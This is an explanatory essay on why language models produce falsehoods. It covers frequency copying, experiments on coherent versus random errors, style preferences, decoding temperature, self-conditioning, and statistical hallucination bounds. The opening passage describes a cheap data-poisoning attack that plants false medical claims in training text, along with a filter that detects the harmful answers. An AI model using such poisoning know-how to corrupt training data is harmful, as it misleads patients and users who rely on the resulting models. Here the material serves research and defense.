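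False text that makes up only 0.001% of a training collection can still affect a model that copies frequencies, because the effect depends on the share of false statements among pages on the same topic. In a collection the size of Olmo 3's, 0.001% is about 59 million tokens. If an attacker planted that many tokens about a rare drug, and the rest of the collection contained another 59 million about it, half of the training text on that drug would be planted. The model's predictions about everything else would hardly change, and neither would its scores on a general test.

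The attack was also cheap and technically simple, according to the same article. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, says medical models are vulnerable because they rely on unverified text from the internet. Alber and colleagues built a filter that compares a model's answers with a database of biomedical facts. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and about one in five of its alarms was false.

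The study supports the idea that false text leads to false answers, because the researchers changed the text and the answers changed. But a rise of 4.8% under adversarial prompts is modest, and it doesn't show that the model repeated the planted claims at the rate they appeared.

### When the training text contradicts itself

A model that perfectly copied the frequencies of statements in web text would not favor true ones. Real networks only approximate such a model, and the approximation might favor the truth. Because correct solutions all follow from one method while mistakes arise in many ways, a network with limited capacity might learn the method but not the mistakes.

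*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests this idea by training small language models from scratch on mathematics problems. The main collection has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct written-out derivation and once with a wrong one. In the "random" condition, each wrong derivation contains an error drawn at random. In the "coherent" condition, one false rule produces all the errors for a given type of problem.

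Researchers usually measure a model's preference for correct answers by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the correct answer and to one wrong answer. Krestnikov explains why this is misleading. Suppose a model has learned that half of the answers are wrong, but not which error goes with which problem. If 12 errors are possible, it assigns 50% to the correct answer and about 4% to each error. The correct answer is then far more probable than any single error, even though the errors together are just as probable as the correct answer. Adding more possible errors widens the gap.

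He therefore compares the correct answer with all the errors that his program could have generated for the problem:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)]

A model that copies frequencies scores exactly 50%, no matter how many errors are possible. The table gives both kinds of measure. Pair accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the correct answer has the lower average loss per token. The last column uses only problems whose answers have the same length, for a reason given below.

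| Parameters | Share against all possible random errors | Share against the one random error in the text | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share against a coherent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 49.3% |

A model with 86 million parameters gives the correct answer 59.0% of the probability against random errors. This is a real preference, but the pairwise measures overstate the excess over 50% by a factor of three or four. With a second collection and a different error generator, the figure was 59.4% at the same size.

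The smaller models score below 50% because they are bad at arithmetic, not because they prefer errors. Krestnikov also trained models on a related collection with no false rule. The largest assigned 99.7% of the probability to the correct answer, but the smallest assigned it only 64.1% and spread the rest over strings that were not in its training data. On the second collection, the preference for correct answers appeared at 12 million parameters, with a share of 57.6%, but not at 3.5 million.

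The preference for correct answers disappears when the false answers follow a coherent rule. The share of comparisons favoring the correct answer originally ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, but the false answers were on average about half a token shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. With lengths matched, the shares are close to 50%. The network can learn a rule that is wrong in the same way every time, just as it learns correct mathematics.

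Wikipedia paragraphs gave a similar result for coherent errors. When Krestnikov replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", the models preferred the true paragraph in only 45.9–48.7% of pairs. Each paragraph had only one false version here, which avoids the problem with pairwise comparison, but he could not match the paragraphs' lengths. He draws no conclusion from replacing names at random, because there are too many possible false versions to add up.

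If the text is split evenly between correct and incorrect answers, a model that gives 59% to the correct answer has an excess log loss of only about 0.016 nats per problem. Since training pushes against this preference, though weakly, the preference must come from how the network learns.

Frequency can easily outweigh the preference for correct answers. With four random errors for every correct derivation, the share of probability on correct answers fell to 36.1% at 86 million parameters. The preference remains, since this is well above the 20% that copying the frequencies would give, but most of the probability is on wrong answers. When the errors followed a coherent rule, making 60% of the derivations false was enough for the models to prefer the false answer in 72% of pairs, and making 80% false raised this to 90%.

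### Errors that a model can predict

Random and coherent errors differ in several ways, so Krestnikov ran another experiment to find out which difference matters. He kept the list of possible errors fixed, at about 17 or 18 per problem, and varied how he chose among them for the training text. In the "learnable" condition, each error is the correct product plus an offset from a table of ten, and the last digit of one number in the problem determines which offset. A network can learn to predict which error will appear in this condition, but not in the random one. These models were larger, and he tested them on problems they had not seen in training.

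| Share of probability on the correct answer | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One coherent rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Learnable choice of error | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

The results hardly changed over a sevenfold range of sizes. The correct answer's share was a few points above 50% when the errors were unpredictable and about six points below 50% when they followed a learnable pattern. It was just under 50% when the choice depended on the last digits of two or three numbers, which is harder to learn.

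In the bottom row, the model still gives the correct answer more probability than the particular error that the pattern selects. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer gets 65.1% of their combined probability. Together, the figures imply that the model gives roughly 43% to the correct answer, 24% to the selected error, and 33% to other errors on the list. A perfect predictor would give half to each of the first two and nothing to the rest. The 33% on errors that the text would never contain for that problem suggests that the network has only partly learned the pattern. Krestnikov says that his saved results cannot distinguish a shift toward the false system from lower confidence in the correct answer.

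One result, from a separate experiment, does not fit. A single false rule added a constant to the first multiplication in a derivation and left the later steps correct. The rule was coherent and allowed only one false answer, and the lengths matched, yet the correct answer got 55.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. Perhaps an error in one step is harder to learn when everything around it follows the normal rules, but the experiments do not show which features of a false rule determine whether a network gives the correct answer more probability.

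The same experiment undermined the theory that had motivated the work. The theory was that networks favor whatever takes less information to describe, so a false rule with more constants should lose more probability to the truth. He raised the number of constants from 1 to 64. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against the one error in the text, as the theory predicts. When measured against all possible errors, it fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. The apparent rise occurred because the network failed to learn the longer table and so spread probability across different possible errors.

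The first version of the work relied on a similar experiment with several competing false rules. Going from one rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79% but left the share at about 48%. Krestnikov now withdraws his earlier claims that the preference grows with the complexity of the false system, that coherent errors push the correct answer below chance, and that the preference exists at every size. To his credit, he published the controls that contradicted them, which makes the remaining results easier to trust.

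These results are still narrow. The mathematics is synthetic, the largest models have about 3 billion parameters, and some of the billion-parameter results come from two training runs. The random and learnable conditions used different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at arithmetic. Architecture may also matter, because a 413-million-parameter model with an older design gave the correct answer only 51.2% of the time when the errors were random. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

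### Style as a clue to reliability

In his main experiments, Krestnikov gave true and false answers the same format, but web pages differ in style, and networks may have learned during pretraining that some styles are more reliable. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Formality is Favored*, using LLaMA2-7B, a pretrained model from Meta. They invented 1,000 people and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. They then wrote conflicting biographies of each person, for example five in newspaper style with one set of facts and five in the style of a novel with another. They trained the model further on these biographies and checked which version of each fact it gave a higher probability.

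It favored the newspaper's version over the novel's in 63.9% of cases, and correctly spelled biographies over badly spelled ones in 59.5%. It showed almost no preference between newspapers and scientific reports (50.3%). It favored newspapers over novels 80.1% of the time on birth dates but only 55.0% on employers. In Pythia, a family of models in several sizes, the preference for newspapers over social media was stronger in larger models.

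Pairwise comparison is less of a problem here than in Krestnikov's experiments. Each person has one birthday in newspaper text and another in novel text, and five biographies give each date, so a model with no preference should favor either about half the time. But neither birthday is true, since the people don't exist. The experiment measures which kind of text a model learns from more readily, and a preference for formal text helps truthfulness only to the extent that formal text is more accurate.

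Li and colleagues think that the models detect which kinds of text agree with other documents. Newspapers mostly do and novels often don't, so a network that detects this difference can learn more from newspapers. To test the idea, they attributed biographies to newspapers with made-up names, so the model could have no prior bias about them. They then added neutral biographies that supported one group of newspapers more often than the other. The model came to favor the better-supported group, even on people for whom there was no extra evidence. It also did so when the groups differed only in whether a volume number was above or below 1,000.

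They could undo the original preference in the same way. The preference for newspapers vanished when neutral biographies supported newspapers and novels equally, and the model favored novels when nine biographies supported the novel for every one that supported the newspaper. This is good evidence that agreement can create such a preference, but it comes from further training on invented biographies. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run the experiment during pretraining, when the original preference would have formed.

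One of Li and colleagues' checks fits poorly with the mixture of authors. In the training text, a novel-style biography always gives the novel's version of the facts, so a perfect predictor should switch to that version when the prompt sounds like a novel. They wrote their test sentences in novel style, and the model still favored the newspaper's version in 64.8% of cases. It seems to have carried the facts over from one style to the other instead of keeping a separate set for each. The test sentences were short and may not have sounded enough like the training biographies. But if the result holds more widely, real models infer less from a prompt's style than a perfect predictor would, and a careless prompt would do less damage than in the example with 27%.

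Both sets of experiments suggest that networks can deviate from simple copying, usually by favoring whatever is more consistent with the rest of the text. This helps with scattered mistakes, such as a misprinted birthday that a hundred other pages get right, but it helps little with the mirror superstition, because everyone who repeats it says seven years.

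## From a forecast of text to an assertion

If a perfect predictor of web text assigns 70% probability to bad luck and 30% to broken glass as answers to the mirror question, it hasn't asserted either answer, so it hasn't made a false statement. A false statement appears when a program picks the bad-luck answer and someone reads it as a claim.

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses a biased coin to show how the right output depends on the task. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time. A model of text about the coin should produce "heads" as often as writers do, which may be more or less than 70%. A program that guesses the next toss should always answer "heads", because that is right 70% of the time, while answering "heads" on a random 70% of tosses and "tails" on the rest is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A program that reports the chance of heads should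 write "70%". Pretraining fits a model to the text, but someone who asks a chatbot a question usually wants the best guess or the chance.

A forecast can also be worse than the best answer the same network could give. Maia-2 is a chess model that predicts the moves of human players at a given rating, including their mistakes. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected over a million positions in which it predicts a blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones. Simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from the network's internal state with about 96% accuracy, which hardly changed with the rating. Retraining only the last layer to output the best move raised accuracy in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8% on held-out positions. The network already solved all of these positions at its highest rating setting,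 so the result doesn't cover chess in general. But here the predicted blunders were forecasts about weak players, and anyone who took them for chess advice would be misreading them.

### Sampling and greedy decoding

Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, while greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. A setting called temperature, T, covers the range in between by replacing each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and a temperature near zero amounts to greedy decoding.

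The table gives the chance of a true answer on three invented questions, assuming that each answer is a single token.

| What authors write | Sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth 60%, one falsehood 40% | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| Truth 40%, one falsehood 60% | 40% | 31% | 0% |
| Truth 30%, seven falsehoods 10% each | 30% | 56% | 100% |

Sampling is right exactly as often as the average author. Greedy decoding is right more often than the average author whenever the truth is the most common single answer, even if 70% of authors get the question wrong, as in the bottom row. In the middle row, sampling repeats the popular error 60% of the time, and greedy decoding repeats it every time.

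The accuracy of greedy decoding is the share of questions on which the true answer is the most probable one. If 70% of the questions resemble the top row and 30% the middle row, greedy decoding gets 70% right and sampling gets 54%. If the shares are reversed, greedy decoding gets 30% right and sampling gets 46%. Lin and colleagues looked for questions that people get wrong, so TruthfulQA probably has a far larger share of questions like the middle row than ordinary trivia does.

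Real answers are several tokens long, so the probability of a true answer can be split among different wordings, each less probable than a false answer. Suppose that 60% of authors know that nothing supernatural follows a broken mirror, but they split evenly between "nothing", "you get broken glass" and "you have to sweep up". Each wording then has a probability of 20%, while the superstition has 40% because everyone who repeats it uses the same phrase. Wagner and Abend discuss this competition between wordings. A common fix is to add up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning, but they point out that it isn't obvious which meaning an answer like "probably heads" should count toward. Superstitions tend to have stock phrases, so I expect greedy decoding to favor them more than the share of authors who repeat them would justify.

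### Chess players, invented facts and shared mistakes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked when a model can outperform everyone who produced its training data. They first proved that a model that fits the data perfectly can't do this through ordinary sampling if every author is equally likely to answer each question, because its expected score is then the average of the authors' scores, which can't exceed the best one. Sampling at low temperature favors the most probable answers, so it works like a vote among the authors, and the winning answers can score higher overall than any one author's.

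They tested this by training models of 50 million parameters to continue written records of games from the chess website Lichess. The models received only the characters of each record, without a board or the rules. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, a second on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. They did not surpass those players at a temperature of 1, and the third model never surpassed its players.

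The next table compares temperatures for the model trained on players rated up to 1000, using positions from 100 of its games against the weakest Stockfish setting.

| Temperature | Move was Stockfish's first choice | Move was among its top five | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22.6% | 56.3% | 37.8% |
| 0.75 | 25.1% | 60.4% | 38.8% |
| 0.001 | 29.6% | 66.9% | 40.0% |

Zhang and colleagues found that the gain, which averaged only about two percentage points despite such a jump in rating, came mostly from a few positions where low temperature helped a lot. They attribute this to weak players blundering in different ways at critical moments, which leaves the good move with the most votes.

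They think the third model failed because its players' moves were less varied. In common positions, variety did fall as the rating cutoff rose. But there were only three cutoffs, and skill and variety changed together across them, so this explanation is plausible but untested. They also report that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. That test doesn't involve popular errors, since the answer, if there is one, is in the passage.

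In a later experiment, described in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a network of facts about fictional people and places. They simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest, then trained GPT-2, a small language model, on paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, greedy decoding gave correct answers over 80% of the time, while accuracy at a temperature of 1 stayed near the level of a single expert. This is the bottom row of the first table on a larger scale. The result depends on the experts' errors being independent, and Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real non-experts often share the same misconceptions.

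Language models share errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. These voters are models rather than web authors, and the weaker ones also lower the vote's score. Still, the 87% is about what we would expect if the wrong options were popular errors, which voting cannot remove.

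### What the author knew and the model doesn't

The people who wrote the training text often knew things that the text before a given word doesn't reveal. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the consequences with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that has watched many such experts, but never learns in advance where the prize is, correctly gives each box a 50% chance of being opened. Once an expert opens box 1, the model can be certain that the prize is there.

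If the model chooses a box itself and picks box 1 at random, it will forecast a 100% chance of a prize, because every box an expert opened in the past had the prize in it. The correct figure is 50%, because the model picked at random.

The same thing can happen in a biography. Suppose a prompt begins the life of an obscure violinist, and a model's best forecast spreads her birth year evenly over 1930 to 1939. Biographers know the year and always print it correctly. If the model reads "born in 1934" on a biographer's page, Bayes' rule gives

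P(1934 is right | the page says 1934) = (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0) = 100%

The 1 and the 0 are the chances that a biographer would write 1934 if it were the right year and if it were a wrong one. When a program draws 1934 from the forecast instead, the draw is just as likely whatever the real year is, so these two factors should both be 0.1:

P(1934 is right | the program drew 1934) = (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 10%

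Ortega and colleagues call the first calculation conditioning and the second intervening. A language model receives the same tokens in both cases and always conditions. If the biography continues "In 1961, the year she turned", the model therefore puts nearly all its probability on 27. This is a correct forecast of a biographer's page, but the probability it gives to the violinist having turned 27 that year should be 10%.

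*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the related point that a prompt conditions a model on certain text existing in the world, never on the facts themselves. According to the post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, sampling from the forecast is equivalent to guessing the facts that the author knew and then writing with the confidence of someone who had observed them, so nothing in the output marks those facts as guesses.

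In this example, self-conditioning doesn't increase the number of false statements on average. The year and the age each have a 10% chance of being right, whether or not they agree. But self-conditioning makes them right or wrong together, so the biography is consistent and harder to doubt. If the model treated its draw as an intervention, it might give the year as 1934 and the age as 31, and the inconsistency would reveal that it had guessed.

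The harm is greater when later evidence should correct the first guess. Ortega and colleagues simulated a model that chose among five slot machines by imitating an expert who usually picks the best one. In three sample runs of 20 rounds, the version that conditioned on its own choices settled on the wrong machine twice, while the version that treated them as interventions found the best machine every time. Three runs are few, but the results agree with the theory.

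In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe a language model that doesn't have enough information to identify who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. At the next step, its input names Maxwell as the author, and it may generate further claims based on that name. They argue that neither a larger model nor more of the same data would fix this, and Ortega and colleagues say the same of the bias in their setting.

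More data could help with the violinist, since the population minimizer would encode her birth year. But the same problem would remain after "My grandmother Anna was born in", which could begin thousands of family histories with different years. More text wouldn't solve it, because the prompt doesn't identify which Anna it is about. The gap shrinks when the prompt contains more information, because the author then has less information that the model lacks.

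### Why uncertainty rarely appears as "I don't know"

If a program restarts the model's biography of the violinist ten times, the results will probably give several different birth years. The spread shows the model's uncertainty, but someone who reads a single biography sees only one year. The model could write that the year is unknown, but it is only as likely to do so as biographers are, and they seldom do. Biographers who know the year have no reason to call it unknown, and people who know nothing about the violinist don't write her biography.

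Nobody seems to have measured how often web text admits ignorance. It surely varies, since people say "no idea" in a chat more often than in an encyclopedia. The nearest thing is a setting in the simulation by Abreu and colleagues that controls how far experts keep to what they know. An expert who is right about a topic with probability s writes down a fact from it with probability

αs + (1 − α)

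At α = 0, experts write about all topics equally, and at α = 1, they never write about topics they know nothing about. Even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, the trained model reached nearly perfect accuracy with enough experts and a high enough α.

Text can therefore be more truthful when ignorant authors stay silent. Suppose one author in ten knows a fact and the other nine share the same wrong belief. At α = 0.8, the nine each write with probability 0.2, so 36% of the statements are true and greedy decoding repeats the error. At α = 0.9, 53% are true and greedy decoding gets it right. But authors who stay silent don't write "I don't know" either, so a text predictor can't learn to write it from them.

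The answer also depends on how the program chooses from the model's predictions. Suppose 2% of biographies say at this point that the date of birth is unknown, and the model has no information about the date. Each of the 365 days then gets a probability of about 0.27%, so "unknown" is the most probable complete answer. But greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step. If the month comes first, each month has a probability of about 8%, compared with 2% for "unknown", so the program picks a month and then completes the date.

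Copying the admissions of ignorance in web text wouldn't solve the problem, because they reflect what the author didn't know, not what the model doesn't know. If 5% of replies to an easy question are "no idea", a perfect predictor outputs that in 5% of its samples, even when all the other replies agree on the right answer. If only experts answer a question, it never outputs "no idea", even when its probability is spread over many different answers. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* makes this point about models that imitate people who know more or less than they do.

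A reader can sometimes recover the uncertainty by drawing many samples. But samples can also vary because the people who wrote the text were all confident and disagreed, and they will agree on a popular error that everyone repeats. Wagner and Abend recommend having the model write out a probability instead. If a model only predicts text, however, how often it writes "90%" reflects what people write after such questions. The number becomes an estimate about the world only if the prompt or further training makes it one.

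### Whether a perfect predictor would recognize its own output

One might object that a perfect predictor would notice that a machine had written the text, so it wouldn't mistake its own sample for something a biographer knew. The post *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs* expects that future models will probably be able to tell. They might then imitate earlier models whose outputs are in the training data, and the post says it is unclear what the correct continuation would be.

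A program that samples from the population minimizer at a temperature of 1, starting from an ordinary prompt, produces every text with exactly the probability that the source does, so the text is no evidence about which of the two wrote it. The ideal reasoner with finite data can't tell either, because she would have to know the right birth year to spot the wrong one. Current models can be detected because their errors build up over a long text, but a perfect predictor doesn't have that problem.

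Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which makes its output easy to recognize. If that token has a probability of 0.6 at each step, a person would choose it 100 times in a row with a probability of less than one in 10²². A strange prompt or a chat format could also indicate that a machine wrote the text. Much of today's web is machine-written, so a perfect predictor would assign that possibility some probability from the start.

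Suppose, then, that it gives a probability w to the hypothesis that a language model wrote the biography and drew the year at random. The chance that 1934 is right becomes

(1 − w) × 100% + w × 10%

which is 19% for w = 0.9. On this point the objection succeeds, because recognizing the text as machine-written removes most of the false inference about the violinist.

It has much less effect on the next word. The predictor still has to forecast what follows. In machine-written biographies, "born in 1934" is followed by an age of 27 in 1961, because the earlier models also conditioned on their own output. So a perfect predictor would write 27 while giving 1934 only a 19% chance of being right. It would write a correction only if machine-written pages on the web often contained one there. If the web contained no text of this kind, the loss would hardly constrain the answer.

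Adding the model's output to the training text doesn't help by itself. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a model on a web full of its own text would only confirm its delusions. Douglas and colleagues prove that retraining a model on its own actions removes them, but their training data include the outcomes of those actions. In one of their examples, a model imitates a stock trader who knows which way the price will move. The model buys or sells at random and predicts a profit either way. Retraining on its own trades would add the resulting losses to its training data. When a model makes up a birth year, no similar evidence of the error appears unless someone looks up the real year.

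## Why a model trained on error-free text would still state falsehoods

Suppose someone deleted every false statement from the web, including superstitions about mirrors and misprinted birthdays, and trained a language model on the rest. A model that matched the distribution of this text exactly would make no errors, as Kalai and colleagues grant, but nobody could collect enough documents to train it. Their theorems are therefore about models that learn from a limited sample.

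"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses birthdays as its main example. When asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. There is no popular myth about Kalai's birthday, so the chatbot was probably not repeating a common error. It seems to have produced dates without having learned the correct one.

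### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2024) gave an early version of the argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They imagine a post saying that someone named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because of the good reviews. Even if the post is true, a model that hasn't seen it can't work out that it is, because no rule connects it to anything else on the web. They call such facts arbitrary. People write many posts like this, so a good text predictor has to give new ones some probability. But a post the model makes up will almost always be false, because there are far more false lunch stories than true ones.

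A predictor can estimate how much probability to give to facts it hasn't seen by counting the facts that appear exactly once in its data. This method goes back to Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a collection has 100 statements of people's birthdays, and 20 of them are about someone whose birthday is stated nowhere else in the collection. If we set aside one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 99 don't give that person's birthday. The next statement from the source is in nearly the same position as the one we set aside, so the chance that it will give an unseen birthday is also about 20%.

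The algebra is short. If the source states fact i with probability pᵢ and the collection has N independent statements, then on average

share of the source's statements that give an unseen fact = Σ pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ

share of the collection that states a fact found only once = Σ pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹

These averages differ by at most 1/N. The actual values vary with the sample, but not by much. According to a result by McAllester and Ortiz that the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* quotes, they differ by less than 0.6 percentage points in at least 99% of samples of a million statements. (That paper is the version of Kalai and colleagues' work that *Nature* published in 2026.)

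Kalai and Vempala combine this estimate with calibration. They call a model calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with probability about z appear in natural text with an average frequency of about z. This condition applies to pieces of information rather than to tokens. Old models that predict each word from the previous two are calibrated on tokens, but they rarely invent facts because they mostly produce gibberish.

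If 20% of the source's statements give facts that the model hasn't seen, a calibrated model must put roughly 20% of its probability on statements it hasn't seen. It can't tell the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. The simplest bound that Kalai and Vempala prove holds with 99% confidence:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√N

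A hallucination here is a plausible falsehood. The bound also assumes that no unseen fact is much more probable than the rest. It covers only text generated without a prompt, and it does not account for the answer "I don't know". The third term is negligible for lunches, but for birthdays, which have 364 wrong dates for each right one, it is 300/364, or 82%. The bound is therefore useless for birthdays unless nearly every fact appears only once.

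### Producing a true statement is at least as hard as recognizing one

Kalai and colleagues later gave a more general argument without these limits. They used a language model to classify statements as valid or invalid, and showed that if it classifies them badly, it must also generate errors.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, and write |V| and |E| for how many there are of each. As before, p is the source, which produces only valid statements, and q is the model. The judge takes a test in which half of the items are statements from the source and half are random errors from E. It calls a statement valid if q gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. Then, for any model,

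error rate ≥ 2 · misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a sample from the model is an error. The misclassification rate is the share of test items that the judge gets wrong. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many ways to be wrong. To define δ, let A be the set of statements that the judge calls valid. Then δ is the difference between the probability that the model gives to A and the probability that the source gives to A:

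δ = |q(A) − p(A)|

The proof takes a few lines. Errors and valid statements each make up half of the test, so twice the misclassification rate equals the share of errors that the judge accepts plus the share of the source's statements that it rejects. Each error it accepts has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors it accepts is at most the probability that the model gives them. The share of the source's statements that it rejects is 1 − p(A), which is at most 1 − q(A) + δ. Part of 1 − q(A) is the model's probability for rejected errors. The rest is its probability for rejected valid statements, which is at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Adding these up gives

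2 · misclassification rate ≤ error rate + |V|/|E| + δ

which is the bound in a different order.

For example, suppose the birthdays of 1,000 people appear equally often in a source, and a model has learned all the names but only 800 of the birthdays. It gives each of the 800 correct statements a probability of 0.1%, and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 73,000 possible statements about the other 200 people. Each of these gets 0.00027%, just below the threshold of 1/364,000. The judge therefore accepts the 800 known birthdays and rejects everything else. It wrongly rejects 20% of the source's statements, so its misclassification rate is 10%. The model and the source both give A a probability of 80%, so δ is zero. The bound is 20% − 0.27%, or 19.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

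The proof applies however the model produces its text. A common explanation of hallucination is that a model writing one word at a time can start a sentence it cannot finish truthfully, such as one that begins with a person's name and "was born on". Kalai and colleagues reply that next-word predictions can represent any distribution over documents, so from a statistical point of view, writing word by word is not an additional source of error. A system that produced whole documents at once would face the same bound if it fitted the text equally well.

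### Why training makes the miscalibration small

The bound would be empty if δ were large, so the argument depends on training to make it small. Take all the statements in A, multiply their probabilities by a factor s, and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. The model's log loss becomes

L(s) = L(1) − p(A) · ln s + ln [1 + (s − 1) · q(A)]

At s = 1, the slope of this curve is q(A) − p(A), which has size δ. If δ isn't zero, changing s slightly in one direction would lower the loss, so training hasn't reached a minimum. For example, if the model gives A a probability of 60% and the source gives it 80%, setting s to 2.67 would correct the mismatch and reduce the loss by 0.09 nats per statement.

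A network has no single parameter that does this rescaling. Kalai and colleagues argue that any family of models flexible enough to approximate the rescaling should end up with a small δ. Their argument is plausible for large networks but doesn't prove that a particular network has a small δ. One can check a particular network by comparing how often training documents and the network's own samples exceed the threshold.

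The evidence they cite is less direct. On a multiple-choice exam, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala, who use the same graphs, note that calibration on such an exam differs from calibration of the statements a model generates.

A small δ is also a weak requirement. A model that gives every plausible statement the same probability has a δ of zero, even though it doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones. Because the theorem requires only a small δ, the bound can apply to models that are far from perfect.

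### A singleton rate of 20%

To apply the reduction to birthdays, Kalai and colleagues define an "arbitrary facts" model. Each prompt, such as a question about one person's birthday, has a single correct answer, which nature picks at random from a list and independently of every other prompt. The text answers correctly with some fixed probability for each prompt and otherwise contains "I don't know", which counts as valid. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of the N training examples whose prompt gets an answer exactly once in the collection. If every prompt has at least |E| possible wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99%, any learning algorithm produces a model with

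error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The main step in the proof is about prompts whose answers don't appear in the training data. Because the correct answers to these prompts are random, we can imagine that they are picked after training, when the judge has already made its decisions about all 365 dates. The test gives the one correct date as much weight as all the wrong dates combined, so the judge is wrong half of the time on average, whatever it decided. Twice its misclassification rate is therefore about equal to the share of the source's examples whose answers it hasn't seen, which the singleton rate estimates. The 2/|E| is the earlier ratio |V|/|E|, since there are two valid responses, the correct date and "I don't know".

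Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm that does about as well as the theorem allows. It memorizes every answer in the training data. On other prompts it says "I don't know" as often as the text would, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its δ is zero, and with a probability of at least 99%, its error rate is at most

sr − sr/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* has the same constants in both formulas but numbers the theorems differently. It also proves that the algorithm is calibrated at every threshold, not only at 1/|E|.

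The table applies both formulas to birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and a δ of zero. A positive δ would lower each value in the middle column by δ.

| Birthday statements in the training data | Any algorithm's error rate is at least | The memorizing algorithm's is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | no bound (the formula is negative) | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
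| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

A singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 20% only for very large collections, though people often quote the result without these qualifications. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum is less than 10%. Most of the gap arises because the proof allows for the possibility that a few unseen prompts account for much of the missing probability. If the unseen birthdays are all rare, a calibrated model's real error rate should be close to 20% even with a million examples.

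The memorizing algorithm gets every singleton right, because the answer is in its training data. Its errors are about people whose birthdays are missing from that data, and the singletons matter only because they indicate how common such people are.

The singleton rate is also a share of examples rather than of facts. Suppose a collection has 91 statements of Einstein's birthday and one statement each for nine other people. Then 90% of the birthdays appear only once, but the singleton rate is 9%. The error rate is likewise measured over questions that come up as often as they do in the text, so most of them would be about Einstein. If people ask a chatbot mainly about little-known people, it could be wrong much more often than the formula suggests.

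### Which facts the argument leaves out

The statistical argument that a model will state falsehoods doesn't apply to facts that follow rules. A model can learn from examples how to compare numbers, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for it to make mistakes about whether 572 is less than 120,523. Kalai and colleagues likewise say that models rarely misspell words because they can learn what correct spelling looks like.

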